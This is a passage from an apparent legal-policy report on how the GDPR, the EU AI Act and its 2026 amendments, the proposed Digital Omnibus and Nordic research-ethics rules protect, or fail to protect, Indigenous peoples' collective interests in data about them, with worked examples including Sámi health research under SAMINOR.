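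These rules would have given the Havasupai donors a better argument than they had in Arizona, but they might still have lost. Explicit consent must be for specified purposes, and a form about behavioural and medical disorders doesn't obviously cover research on ancient migration. However, the university could have relied on a national research law instead of consent, if there was one. The GDPR would also have done little to help the donors recover their blood, because it applies to information, and Article 4 defines genetic data as information that results from sources such as the analysis of a biological sample.

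Article 89 contains a safeguard that suits individuals better than communities. Researchers must use data that no longer identifies anyone if they can achieve their purpose with it. This protects a donor who does not want her employer to see a diagnosis, but it does not stop others from drawing conclusions about all members of a people from the anonymised data. Anonymisation also takes the dataset outside the GDPR.

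Member states could do more for communities than the GDPR does, though it does not require them to. Article 9(4) lets them add conditions, including limits, on the use of genetic, biometric and health data. Article 9(2)(a) also lets them decide that a person's consent is not enough to lift the ban on processing such data. A state such as Finland or Sweden could try to use these clauses to require an Indigenous institution's approval before anyone studies its people's DNA. The wording looks broad enough to allow this, but a court might object that such a rule restricts members who want to take part.

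### Where groups appear

The GDPR includes groups mostly as a way for individuals to be heard or to combine their claims. Nolan finds that the law uses the individual to determine when it applies, whose interests count in judging whether processing is lawful, and who has rights and remedies. Nolan warns that this design may leave out some people and data and that it makes individuals responsible for defending themselves, but does not call the GDPR entirely individualistic.

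Article 35 comes closest to community consultation. A controller must write an impact assessment before starting processing that is likely to be high-risk. Under Article 35(9), it must also seek the views of data subjects "or their representatives" where appropriate. A university could therefore ask an Indigenous people's council what it thinks of a genetic study. But the controller decides whether consultation is appropriate, and it may limit the consultation to protect commercial interests. It also does not need the agreement of those it consults, so the university could record the council's objection and go ahead with the study.

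The assessment must also take into account the legitimate interests of "other persons concerned", which could include the 800 villagers who gave no data. A regulator could use this phrase to ask the university why it named the village, but the phrase gives those villagers no say in the decision.

Article 80 lets a data subject ask a non-profit organisation to complain to a regulator or go to court for them, and to claim compensation where national law allows it. Member states may also let such organisations complain or sue without anyone's request, but not claim compensation. The organisation must be properly constituted under the law of a member state, have public-interest aims and work on data protection. An Indigenous council in Peru would normally fail the first condition, so it would have to find a European organisation willing to take the case.

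The EU's Representative Actions Directive of 2020, which member states have had to apply since June 2023, also lets approved bodies, typically consumer associations, act for consumers. When a trader breaches the GDPR or another listed law, these bodies can ask a court to stop the practice or to award compensation to the consumers it harmed. Consumers who live outside the court's country must opt in to be covered by a compensation case, so people abroad would first have to hear about it. The directive is also a poor fit for research, because someone who gives blood to a university is not buying anything from a trader.

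Pooling claims can make a lawsuit worthwhile. If a company's breach costs 10,000 people €50 each, nobody will hire a lawyer to recover €50, but an association might well sue for €500,000. However, an association can only pool claims that individuals already have, and the villagers who never took part in the kidney study had no individual claims.

A collective right would let a people's institutions do things no member could do alone, such as refuse a study of the whole people. Neither Article 80 nor the directive gives them that power. A representative can help a donor who objects but can't override another donor's consent.

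The drafters recognised collective authority in other settings. Article 88 lets member states protect employees' data through collective agreements, which unions negotiate for the whole workforce. Article 91 lets churches and religious communities keep their own comprehensive data protection rules if they already had them when the GDPR entered into force and bring them into line with it. They may also have a separate supervisory authority. Both arrangements remain within the GDPR's limits, and neither amounts to sovereignty. But they suggest that European data law can accommodate a community with its own rules and regulator, although the GDPR has no similar article for Indigenous peoples.

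### Four datasets

The table shows how the provisions work together for four kinds of data that a community might want to protect. Its entries apply when a university in the EU holds the data and there is no additional national rule.

| Dataset | Coverage | Remedy | Control by the community |
|---|---|---|---|
| A named health record | Yes, with extra protection under Article 9 | The patient can complain, sue and claim compensation | None |
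| A village disease rate | No, unless the village is so small that the rate identifies people | None for the rate itself | None |
| A map of grazing routes | Only where a route can be linked to a particular person | That person | None |
| Recordings of elders' speech | Yes, while the speaker is alive and identifiable | The speaker | None |

The health record is the kind of data the GDPR handles best, and few patients would want a council to decide who reads it.

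The GDPR covers a disease rate only if people can be identified from it. The village's 15% identifies nobody, but a rate of 100% in a hamlet of four people reveals every resident's diagnosis to anyone who knows who lives there. The GDPR would apply to that rate, and the four residents could complain.

The university in the village example broke no rule. If it had broken the law while collecting the data, villagers who weren't in the study might also have been able to claim compensation. Article 82 gives that right to "any person" who suffers damage because of an infringement, not just to data subjects. But a later paragraph of the same article refers to compensating "the data subject", so a court could well read the right more narrowly.

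The GDPR tends to cover less of the grazing map as more people share the land. A route that only one herder uses reveals where he works and perhaps where he sleeps, so it is personal data if somebody can link it to him. Tracking collars on his animals could reveal the same things. A map of pastures that forty families share probably identifies none of them. Yet this map may matter most to the community, for instance if a mining company wants to know which valleys herders use in which months. The herder may be able to have his own route corrected or deleted, but the forty families have no right under the GDPR to keep the shared map from the company.

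The elder's voice on a recording can identify her, particularly if her name is on the tape, and after *EDPS v SRB* her opinions clearly count as information about her. The recording may also reveal her ethnic origin, in which case Article 9 applies. While she is alive, she can use her rights against the archive, subject to the exceptions for archives and research. The community can't stop her from agreeing to a use it opposes, even if its own rules reserve the story she tells for certain listeners.

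Most of the GDPR's protections for a recorded speaker end when she dies. An elder whom a linguist recorded at 70 in 1990 would be 106 today, so many speakers in older archives are outside the GDPR. If she talks about relatives who are still alive, those passages may remain personal data about them. The songs, place names and grammar are not personal data about anyone. For a people whose last fluent speakers have died, the GDPR offers very little protection against the use of those recordings to train a speech model.

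The last column, on control, is the same in every row because no article gives a community the power to decide anything. Better enforcement might improve remedies, but communities could gain control only through a change in the law or an agreement outside it.

### The Digital Omnibus

The GDPR's text may soon change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. The part that postponed duties under the AI Act is already in force, but the part that would amend the GDPR is not. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, agreed its negotiating position on the GDPR amendments on 21 October 2026.

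White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the Commission had wanted to amend Article 4(1) so that data that could be used to identify someone would not necessarily be personal. European data protection regulators opposed this in a joint opinion in February 2026. Wojciech Wiewiórowski, who heads the EDPS, said the change would "significantly narrow the concept of personal data".

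The Council chose to keep the definition and add wording on pseudonymisation and on when someone is identifiable. The journalist Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, argues that the definition is unchanged only on the surface, because the Council intends the new pseudonymisation rules to make AI training easier. This dispute matters less for communities than for individuals, since the 15% rate and the common grazing map would be outside the GDPR under either version.

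The Council also wants a new Article 88bis that would let companies process personal data to develop and operate AI on the basis of their legitimate interests, without asking for consent. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Daten-Omnibus* that many providers already rely on this basis, although its legality is disputed, and that the new article would settle the dispute in their favour. People would keep the right to object.

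noyb argues that the new article would presume that a company's interest outweighs the individual's, even for people who were never its customers, and calls this "digital expropriation". It also points out that the safeguards the Council lists, including the right to object, already exist. But legitimate interest under Article 6 has always required weighing the company's interests against the data subject's. If regulators and courts keep applying that test in full, the new article would change less than noyb fears.

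Because Article 3(1) applies regardless of nationality, a weaker rule for companies in the EU would also weaken protection for people in Peru or Kenya whose data those companies hold. Individuals there could object if they learned that a company was using their data. But a people, as a group, would have no right to object to the use of its language in a training set under either the current law or the weaker one.

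A less prominent change, to the definition of "scientific research", may matter more for Indigenous peoples. The Council supports a definition based on principles and new exemptions for research, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026). If the definition is broad enough to include commercial laboratories, more organisations could use the research privileges. The Council would also allow some use of sensitive data in developing AI, with safeguards that it says it has strengthened.

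None of this is settled. A compromise text in June already dropped the clause on AI training once, according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026). Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position in October, Rudl reports, though Germany's known objections were largely about cookie banners and the lack of an impact assessment.

The Council can't begin negotiations with the European Parliament until the Parliament has its own position, which Rudl expects in February 2027. noyb's *Ranking* (2026) counts more than 1,000 amendments that members of the Parliament have tabled on the GDPR and online privacy. Ströbele Romero's *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (2026) reports that the Parliament's camps were still far apart in early October. The GDPR's present text remains the law until the two institutions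 agree.

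## What the AI Act's text covers and leaves out

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) does not mention Indigenous peoples, and neither does *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended it in July 2026. The Act's closest passages are a few references to minorities. Its preamble lists "membership of a national minority" among the traits that software might infer from someone's body or voice, and it names ethnic and religious minorities among the people whom manipulative AI could exploit. An Indigenous person in the EU may benefit from these passages as a member of a minority, but they give Indigenous peoples no collective say over AI systems.

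A law can protect people without naming them. For example, the GDPR protects the farmer in Peru whose DNA is in Leiden, because a European university controls her data. The AI Act is mainly a product-safety law. Whether it applies depends mostly on where a company sells a system and where people use its results.

### Who falls under Article 2

The Act puts most of its duties on providers, which develop AI and market it under their own name, and deployers, which use it in their work. Article 2 includes four rules about location:

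- The Act applies to any provider that sells an AI system or a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the provider is based.
- It applies to deployers that are established or located in the EU.
- It applies to foreign providers and deployers if somebody uses their system's output in the EU.
- It applies to "affected persons that are located in the Union", in the wording that artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 2* reproduces.

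The rule on output stops companies from avoiding the Act by sending work abroad. Without it, a bank in Milan could send its customers' files to a contractor in Manila, have an unregulated system score them there, and act on the scores in Milan. According to the preamble, the rule is meant to protect people "located in the Union" and covers output "intended" for use in the EU. Article 2 requires only that the output be used there. Courts will have to decide whether a foreign company is responsible for a use it didn't expect.

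The Act never defines "affected person", but it refers to affected persons located in the EU, and that limit could matter a great deal to people in the Global South. If a French consulate in Lagos uses software to assess visa applications, the French state has a deployer's duties even though the applicant is in Nigeria. But she may not have the rights the Act gives to affected persons, because she is not located in the EU.

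Visa and border systems are probably where Europe's use of AI affects people from the Global South most directly, and campaigners think the Act is weakest there. In December 2022, more than 150 organisations signed Amnesty International's letter *The EU AI Act must protect people on the move*, asking the EU to ban both software that profiles migrants as security risks and the forecasts authorities use to stop people from reaching Europe. They also wanted groups, not only individuals, to be able to seek redress.

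The final Act classes some migration software as high-risk, but not forecasting tools or fingerprint scanners, according to a coalition of campaign groups in Amnesty International's *EU's AI Act fails to set gold standard for human rights* (2024). The EU's large migration databases have until 2030 to comply. Migration authorities record their systems in a non-public part of the EU's database of high-risk systems. Border agencies have a case for keeping some operational details secret, but it is a weak reason to hide a system's existence from visa applicants.

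Article 2 also excludes AI used solely for military, defence or national security purposes, and AI developed solely for scientific research. A linguistics department could train a model on an Indigenous language for its own research and have no duties under the Act, though the GDPR and the university's ethics rules might still apply.

### Where groups appear

The Act mentions groups more often than the GDPR does, including in some of its strictest provisions. Article 5(1)(a) bans AI that uses subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort the behaviour of "a person or a group of persons" in a way that causes or is likely to cause significant harm. Article 5(1)(b) bans AI that exploits a specific group's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a social or economic situation, under the same conditions of distorted behaviour and actual or likely significant harm. The preamble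 gives ethnic minorities and people in extreme poverty as examples of such groups and says that harm can build up over time.

These bans could stop an app that manipulates poor families into loans they can't repay. They would not have helped the village in the kidney disease study, where the insurer charged people more without manipulating anyone.

Article 10 sets standards for the data used to train and test high-risk systems. The data must be sufficiently representative, have suitable statistical properties for the people or groups on whom the system will be used, and take account of the geographical setting. Software that decides which emergency patients a hospital in Lapland treats first should therefore work for Sámi patients as well as Finnish ones. This protects patients against a tool that developers tested only in Helsinki. It also gives developers a reason to collect more data about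 Sámi patients, but Article 10 does not require them to ask a Sámi institution.

Article 27 requires some deployers to assess a high-risk system's impact on fundamental rights before they use it. The assessment must identify the groups likely to be affected and the specific risks to them. The duty applies to public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI to score borrowers or to price life and health insurance. *The EU AI Act in Development Practice* (2025) objects that this excludes big technology companies, which is mostly right, since Article 27 covers them only when they fall into one of these groups. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) adds that cloud contracts and investments in data centres do not trigger an assessment.

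The village's insurer would therefore have had to carry out an assessment if an AI system had set the surcharge, but not if an employee had written the rule. In that assessment, the insurer would have had to name the villagers as an affected group, and it would have had to send the results to a regulator. But the coalition points out that Article 27 does not explicitly require a deployer to judge whether a risk is acceptable or to prevent it. The deployer only has to state what it will do if the harm occurs.

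Negotiators removed a duty to involve affected people from the draft in the last stage of negotiations. The preamble now says only that deployers could involve representatives of affected groups. The assessment is about the rights in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. The *ADAPT Centre Contribution on Implementation of the EU AI Act* (2025) counts 17 Charter rights named in the Act's preamble. The Charter doesn't include a people's right to self-determination, so a deployer could complete every part of the assessment without asking whether an Indigenous people wanted the system.

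Participation also appears in Article 95, on voluntary codes of conduct. Companies may use these codes to promise diverse design teams, a role for stakeholders and attention to vulnerable groups. Regulators must consider the needs of small and medium-sized companies when they encourage such codes. The 2026 amendments extended this requirement to companies that have just outgrown that category, but added nothing about communities.

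### Who can act

Under Article 85, "any natural or legal person" with grounds to suspect a breach of the Act can complain to a market surveillance authority, the national regulator that enforces it. An Indigenous council in Peru could complain in its own name, whereas under the GDPR it would normally need a European organisation to bring a case for its members. The coalition criticised the Act for not giving public-interest organisations this right, but "legal person" seems to include them.

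A complaint may have little effect. The authority must take it into account, but the Act gives the complainant no right to a decision and, unlike the GDPR, no special right to challenge the authority's inaction in court. Since July 2026, complaints about a chatbot whose maker also built the underlying model can lead the Commission's AI Office to investigate. Any fine the Office imposes goes into the EU budget.

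Article 86 gives a person the right to an explanation when a deployer uses a high-risk system to make a decision that significantly affects her and that she thinks has harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right belongs to one person and concerns one decision, so a village council could not use it to find out how a system treats the village. The right formally began to apply in August 2026, but most of the rules that define high-risk systems don't apply until December 2027, and people probably can't rely on it before then.

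Article 110 adds the Act to the laws that consumer associations can enforce under the Representative Actions Directive. This helps consumers who bought or used a product, but it rarely helps people assessed by someone else's system. The Act gives nobody a right to compensation, though it leaves intact existing claims, such as those over defective products.

Article 77 lets equality bodies and other public authorities that protect fundamental rights obtain a company's documents through the market surveillance authority. This could be the most useful route for a community that suspects discrimination but can't inspect the system. An Indigenous parliament would have the same power only if its state had given it the task of supervising or enforcing EU rights law.

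### A banned tool made for export

Suppose a company in Lyon develops software that infers pupils' emotions from their faces in class. Article 5 bans such software in the EU, but the company sells it only to a school authority on another continent.

The sale is legal under the Act. Article 5 prohibits placing a banned system on the market, putting it into service or using it, but the Act defines the first two as taking place in the EU. Developing the software in Lyon and shipping it abroad therefore doesn't count as either. The coalition notes that exported high-risk systems don't have to meet the Act's technical and transparency standards either.

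The answer may be different if the company also runs the software from Lyon for the school authority. It might then count as a deployer established in the EU, and Article 2 does not require the people a deployer watches to be in the EU. The GDPR would apply more clearly, since it covers companies in the EU that process data for a foreign customer. Much of the pupils' protection therefore depends on whether the company sells a copy of the software or runs it as a service.

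Amnesty International's *Lawmakers reluctant to stop EU companies profiting from surveillance and abuse* calls the export gap a "flagrant double-standard". It reports that China used surveillance systems from French, Swedish and Dutch companies in programmes aimed at Uyghurs and other mainly Muslim groups, and that Israeli police used a Dutch company's cameras in occupied East Jerusalem. These examples show that the trade exists, but not how much of it an export ban in the Act would have stopped, since an ordinary camera is not a banned AI system.

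European public money has also paid for surveillance abroad. In 2021, Privacy International and five other organisations complained about the EU Emergency Trust Fund for Africa to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. The EU set up the fund in 2015 to address irregular migration, and it had projects in 26 countries. According to the complainants, during a crackdown on activists in Niger, one project supplied the country with drones, cameras, surveillance software, a wiretapping centre and a device that identifies nearby mobile phones.

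The European Commission replied that no law required a human rights impact assessment before such projects. It said experts reviewed each proposal, that it could suspend funding, and that partner governments were mainly responsible for respecting human rights. It had also told one complainant that the fund had no mandate to monitor how countries used the tools after a project ended.

The European Ombudsman's *Decision on how the European Commission assessed the human rights impact*, dated 28 November 2022, found that the Commission could not show that it assessed these risks coherently. The Ombudsman's staff reviewed 20 projects. Only three had planning documents that clearly identified a concrete risk to human rights and proposed a way to reduce it. The committee that approved projects could have as little as five working days to study a proposal, and the staff found no evidence that anyone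 had consulted civil society in the countries concerned.

She suggested that every future project have a separate human rights impact assessment. She did not decide whether the EU should have supplied the equipment or investigate whether any government had misused it. Access Now, one of the complainants, reports that in November 2023 she also called on the EU's diplomatic service to give human rights more weight in its civilian missions abroad.

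The AI Act would have changed little about the trust fund. The Act applies to EU institutions when they provide or deploy AI, and a donor that pays for another government's equipment normally does neither. Much of the equipment in Niger, such as the wiretapping centre, may not have been AI anyway.

### Should a product-safety law stop at the border?

There is a good case for limiting the Act to the EU's own market. Most of the Act rests on the EU's power to harmonise rules for that market, and EU regulators can't inspect an office in Nairobi. If European rules on hiring software applied to Kenyan employers, lawmakers no Kenyan elected would be regulating Kenyan workplaces. Kenya may want stricter, looser or different rules. The limit also has some appeal for anyone who worries about Europe exporting its own idea of rights.

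The EU has a separate law on exports of dual-use technology, which has both peaceful and harmful uses. Defenders of the AI Act can argue that the export law should cover surveillance technology because it lets officials look at the particular buyer. Access Now and six other organisations welcomed parts of that law when the European Parliament adopted it in March 2021, but thought its human rights safeguards were not ambitious enough.

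This case is much stronger for high-risk systems than for banned ones. An employer in Nairobi might have good reasons to use software that doesn't follow every European documentation rule. But the Act's preamble says the banned practices contradict respect for human dignity, which is hard to limit to people in Europe. An export ban would regulate the company in Lyon and leave the foreign government free to make its own laws. The EU already bans the export of equipment that has no practical use except execution or torture.

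A ban wouldn't necessarily protect the pupils, because the school authority could buy similar software from an American or Chinese company. A ban would stop European companies from profiting from the sale and might make the software more expensive or harder to maintain.

### A hiring system in Nairobi

Suppose a bank in Nairobi uses AI to rank job applicants, and a woman with a degree from a rural college gets a low score and no interview. Software that ranks applicants is high-risk under the Act, so from December 2027 a provider selling it in the EU will have to test it for bias.

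If a Kenyan company built the system and the bank's managers read the scores in Nairobi, none of this applies. The same is true if a Berlin company built the system but sells it only outside the EU. A provider that also sells in the EU may find it cheaper to ship the same tested version everywhere, but the Act doesn't require this.

If the bank belongs to a Dutch group and managers in Amsterdam use the scores to choose whom to interview, the output is used in the EU, so the Act applies to the software's provider and to the bank. The applicant could complain under Article 85, but her right to an explanation under Article 86 would be doubtful because she is in Nairobi and may not count as an affected person.

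The GDPR is older than the AI Act and contains less about AI, but it would give her more rights she can use herself. If the Amsterdam office processes her application, she can ask for her data wherever she lives, and she may be able to challenge a decision that software made alone.

### A model trained on Indigenous recordings

The Act reaches furthest abroad when a foreign company sells a general-purpose model in Europe. Suppose an American company trains such a model on thousands of hours of speech from the internet, including an archive of elders telling stories in an Indigenous language of the Amazon. Spotted Elk reports that companies collected much of their training data without the consent of the communities it came from. The GDPR might not apply to the recordings if the company processes them only in the United States, but the AI Act applies because the company sells the model in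 the EU.

Article 53 requires the provider to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content used for training. Under the Commission's July 2025 template, the provider has to name the large public datasets it used and, for content taken from websites, generally the top 10% of domains by amount of content taken. If the provider collected speech from 100,000 domains, it would have to name 10,000. A small archive with 40 hours of recordings would probably be among the 90,000 it could leave out.

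The people might therefore learn from the summary that the company used a well-known collection of recordings, but not which stories were included. If the company disclosed only that it trained the model on more than 100 languages, they wouldn't know whether theirs was one of them. Models that were on the EU market before August 2025 don't need a summary until August 2027.

If the archive were listed, the people could publicise the fact, approach the company or complain that it had broken the rules on summaries. They could not use Article 53 to make the company delete the recordings or pay for them. The article also requires the company to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including respecting owners who have reserved their rights against data mining. But the copyright in a recording often belongs to the archive or the linguist who made it, and a story passed down through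 many generations may have no copyright owner.

*Cultural Rights and the Rights to Development in the Age of AI* (2025) argues that communities have a legitimate interest in deciding how AI systems represent their traditions. The Act's requirements for a summary and a copyright policy do not recognise this interest. A model that only transcribed speech in a community's language would probably not need a summary, because it would not be general-purpose. Yet the community might care most about this kind of model, whether it wanted to build one itself or stop others from doing so.

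### The 2026 amendments and Article 4a

Regulation 2026/1744 has been in force since 27 July 2026. Fazlioglu finds in *Rewriting the rules of AI* that it leaves the Act's overall structure intact. For the cases above, the largest change is that it delays the high-risk duties to December 2027, or August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The EU says it delayed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready, so companies would have had to follow rules without knowing what compliance meant.

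Even after the duties begin, a high-risk system that was already on the market stays exempt until its design changes significantly, and the provider may keep selling new units of the same model. A company that starts selling a hiring tool in November 2027 could therefore sell it unchanged for years. Existing systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by August 2030.

Article 4a, a new provision that already applies, allows companies and public bodies to use sensitive personal data, such as ethnic origin or health, to find and correct bias in AI. The original Act would have allowed this only for providers of high-risk systems. Article 4a also covers deployers of those systems and providers and deployers of other AI, although they have no duty to look for bias. The duty to test high-risk systems starts more than a year after this permission.

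The conditions are strict. The organisation must show that other data, including artificial or anonymised data, would not work. It must limit access, avoid sharing the data with other parties and delete it once it has corrected the bias. It does not need the data subject's consent, because the EU treats correcting bias as a substantial public interest.

There are good reasons for such a rule. Suppose a hospital's software makes mistakes with 500 of 10,000 patients, an error rate of 5%. If 300 of the patients belong to an Indigenous people and the software makes mistakes with 60 of them, their error rate is 20%, compared with about 4.5% for everyone else. The hospital will see only the overall 5% unless somebody records which patients belong to that people.

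Even if a people claims the right to collective consent, Article 4a would let the hospital use its members' data without asking either the patients or the people's institutions. Norway, which is outside the EU, already uses another model for research. According to *Collective interests, health research ethics and data governance for Indigenous Sámi populations*, most health research there using Sámi data needs both individual and collective consent, and a committee appointed by the Norwegian Sámi Parliament decides on collective consent.

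Article 4a helps with accuracy but gives Indigenous peoples no influence over data about them. The Sámi Parliament (Sametinget) wants both. Its *Innlegg ved panelsamtale under FNs ekspertmekanisme for urfolks rettigheter (EMRIP)* warns that models trained on unrepresentative data may give wrong health assessments, and says that Indigenous peoples must have "real influence" over how others collect, govern and use data about them. *Ethical governance of artificial intelligence in digital health for Indigenous populations* similarly concludes that isolated safeguards are not enough.

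The ban on sharing protects the privacy of patients' ethnic origin, but it also appears to prevent the hospital from giving the data to an Indigenous people's own health institution for an independent check. The hospital could share the error rates if they identified nobody, but Article 4a doesn't require it to, so the people might never see the results of a bias test about them.

A veto for the people's council would also have drawbacks, because if the council refused the test, the 60 patients would lose their best chance of having the error found. Some of them might have wanted the test. A reasonable compromise would let the test go ahead but give the people's institutions a role in designing it and a right to the results.

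An EU member state might be able to require this. Article 4a applies in addition to the GDPR, which lets states set further conditions for using health and genetic data. A company could object that the AI Act stops states from adding restrictions on AI. The Act's preamble allows for national laws that pursue other legitimate aims, so a rule covering all research on an Indigenous people, with or without AI, would probably withstand that objection better than a rule aimed only at AI.

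### What the EU told the United Nations

The presidents of the European Parliament and the Council signed the amendments on 8 July 2026. The following week, the European Union told the UN Expert Mechanism that it supported Indigenous participation, consent and data governance. It also warned against AI that enables the misuse of Indigenous knowledge and asked how states could make Indigenous peoples "genuine partners" in shaping the rules while safeguarding their data sovereignty.

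The Act leaves participation to voluntary codes and to deployers who choose to consult. It does not mention consent by a people or Indigenous data governance. The EU had just revised its rules without using the opportunity to address these gaps, and the statement announced no change to EU law.

Diplomats and lawmakers often work separately, which may explain the gap. But the EU could address participation without new legislation. Under the revised Article 27, the AI Office must write a questionnaire to help deployers assess how high-risk systems affect fundamental rights. The Office could include a question on whether the deployer has consulted the institutions of any Indigenous people likely to be affected, and what they said. A deployer could still ignore their views, but the regulator would know what those views were.

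## Sámi research data under the GDPR

The Sámi are the Indigenous people of Sápmi, a region that spans the north of Norway, Sweden and Finland, and Russia's Kola Peninsula. Sweden and Finland apply the GDPR as EU members, and Norway applies it through the European Economic Area, which extends much of EU law to Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein. Sámi in these three Nordic countries therefore have the same data rights as people in Germany, so distance cannot explain gaps in the GDPR's protection of them.

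As a people, the Sámi get less from the EU. The Arctic Institute's *The Sámi Limbo* (2023) reports that the EU promotes Indigenous rights through its aid and diplomacy but has no instrument on those rights for its own territory, leaving the matter to member states. The only EU protocol specifically on Sámi rights concerns reindeer herding.

Siri, Storm Mienna and Axelsson examine the consequences for health research in *Collective interests, health research ethics and data governance for Indigenous Sámi populations*, published in September 2026. They find that the GDPR provides limited safeguards for collective rights. They also see a conflict between these rights and open science, because universities and funders want research data to be easy to find and reuse, while a people with authority over its data may want to limit both. Research ethics rules have to supply the missing safeguards,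 and these rules differ greatly between the three countries.

### Norway, Finland and Sweden

Norway has the strongest arrangement. Its Sámi Parliament adopted ethical guidelines for health research in 2019 and appointed a committee in 2020 to give or refuse collective consent. The current version, *Etiske retningslinjer for samisk helseforskning*, requires this consent for projects that study the Sámi as a group or places where they make up a significant share of the population. A refusal also excludes willing participants who are not Sámi and cannot vote in Sámi Parliament elections.

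The committee decided 44 applications for collective consent between February 2021 and October 2023 and turned down ten, according to *Etiske retningslinjer for samisk helseforskning*, by the committee's chair and secretary, Kvernmo and Eliassen. Some researchers had ignored the guidelines, had not properly described their partnership with Sámi communities, or lacked knowledge of Sámi culture. The committee approved most of the ten on a second attempt, which suggests that it uses its power mainly to make researchers improve their projects.

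This power comes from outside the GDPR. Kvernmo and Eliassen base it on the UN human rights covenants, which take precedence over other Norwegian laws, and on researchers' duty of care under the research ethics act. Siri and colleagues report that only the ethics review board in northern Norway has a formal way of checking for collective consent. Elsewhere in Sápmi, it is largely up to the researcher to ask for it.

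A recent reform may weaken even that check. Studies that use only health registers no longer need an ethics board's approval in advance, according to *Helseforskningsloven* (2026), draft guidance from Norway's health directorate, Helsedirektoratet. For those studies, collective consent will depend more on whoever holds the data.

Finland's guidelines took six years to draft, according to the University of Oulu's *Ethical Guidelines for Research Involving the Sámi People in Finland Released* (2024). Three universities and three Sámi institutions took part. The guidelines cover every discipline, and researchers can also use them elsewhere in Sápmi where no local rules exist. The text published by Siida (2024), the Sámi museum, gives examples of knowledge that communities create and share, such as families' fishing grounds, pastures, sacred places, songs, medicinal plants and reindeer marks.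 Much of this knowledge would fall outside the GDPR, like the shared grazing map discussed earlier. The guidelines recommend a written agreement on who owns the data and who may reuse it. They also recommend storing the data in a Sámi museum, institution or archive.

Siri and colleagues write that Finland has no board to oversee any of this, so researchers regulate themselves. The Sámi Parliament in Finland now has a council that decides on collective consent for research affecting Sámi culture and traditional knowledge, described in its *Research Ethics Council of the Sámi Parliament*. The Parliament approved the council's rules in April 2026, and they expire at the end of 2027. The council's remit clearly covers a study of medicinal plants but may not cover one of blood pressure. The council rests on the Parliament's own rules of procedure, so it probably could not penalise a university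 that ignored a refusal.

Sweden has no national guidelines for Sámi research. In 2024 the Swedish Research Council added the CARE Principles to its general advice on good research but gave no concrete instructions. The nearest substitute is a 2019 policy from Sámiid Riikkasearvi, an association representing members of reindeer herding communities and Sámi associations. It requires individual and collective consent and an agreement on present and future uses of the data. The policy governs research with the association, but other researchers increasingly adopt it voluntarily. For example, the *Protocol paper for healthy ageing for Indigenous communities in India and Sweden* follows the association's guidelines as well as the GDPR.

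A Swedish university that wanted to hand its Sámi data to a Sámi institution would have trouble finding one to take it. *Open science in Sámi research* explains that Sweden has no Sámi university and that its Sámi Parliament has no mandate to coordinate research or take charge of research data. Participants interviewed by Axelsson and Storm Mienna said that Sámi should own and manage the data themselves, but recognised that no system existed for this.

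### A request for SAMINOR data

SAMINOR is a survey of health and living conditions in parts of Norway with both Sámi and non-Sámi residents. UiT The Arctic University of Norway runs it and is the data controller. According to UiT's *SAMINOR 3*, the university collected questionnaires and clinical measurements for the third round from 2023 to 2025. Participants give blood samples and answer questions about illness, violence, discrimination, language and ethnicity.

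SAMINOR participants' consent covers future research and lasts until they withdraw it, according to UiT's *Privacy and consent*. One signature can therefore cover projects that nobody had thought of when the participant signed. The Havasupai dispute began with a similarly broad consent form, but in SAMINOR a Sámi committee considers each new project.

Suppose a researcher in Bergen wants to know whether discrimination raises blood pressure among Sámi adults. UiT's *How to Apply for Data or Biological Material from SAMINOR* sets out most of what she has to do:

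1. **Apply to the project board.** She submits a research plan, a list of the variables she needs and a legal basis under the GDPR. The board checks that her team knows Sámi culture, language and society and that the project fits SAMINOR's aims. It may ask her to shorten the list.
2. **Get collective consent.** She tells the Sámi ethics committee how Sámi communities will benefit and who her Sámi partners are. The committee's guide for applicants, Etisk komité for samisk helseforskning's *Søknadsveileder* (2021), says that partners must be able to change the project. A Sámi researcher on her own team does not count as a partner.
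3. **Get ethics approval.** A regional medical ethics committee reviews the project. If the GDPR requires an impact assessment, she must also finish that before she receives any data.
4. **Sign a contract.** Her university agrees to a time limit. She receives data without names and must delete it when the project ends. If she wants to change the research question or extend the project, she has to go back to the Sámi committee.

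She can apply to all three bodies at once, although UiT recommends starting with SAMINOR. UiT releases nothing until both committees have agreed.

The second step gives the Sámi a protection that the GDPR does not, most clearly when data is anonymous. A student can ask for an anonymised dataset, typically with no more than about 20 variables and with ages grouped into bands. The GDPR no longer applies to this data, and the student needs neither an impact assessment nor approval from the medical ethics committee, but the project still needs collective consent.

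In the kidney disease example, the university could publish the village's disease rate without asking the village. A SAMINOR researcher planning to publish a rate for a mainly Sámi municipality would first have to persuade the committee that the study would benefit Sámi communities and not stigmatise them. UiT also refuses to give SAMINOR data to insurers, employers or the police, though an insurer could still read the published paper.

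This works because UiT holds the data and can refuse to release it. If the researcher in Bergen broke the agreement, UiT could take action under the contract. Participants could also complain to the regulator about misuse of their own data, but the Sámi as a people would have no claim under the GDPR.

### Controller and owner

Siri, Melhus and Broderstad (2024) found that SAMINOR's procedures complied with most of the CARE Principles, but questioned whether SAMINOR achieves Indigenous data sovereignty, because ownership of the data lies outside Sámi control. Broderstad directs SAMINOR, which makes the criticism harder to dismiss. The Sámi Parliament has a seat on the survey's steering committee, alongside regional authorities and others, but the head of a university department chairs the committee.

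In April 2024 the Saami Council, a non-governmental organisation that represents Sámi across borders, adopted the principles in its *Sámi Ownership and Data Access (SODA)*. *SODA* states that the Sámi people and their representative institutions have the right to own and control their data. The principles apply to projects with the Council, and other Sámi institutions can adopt them.

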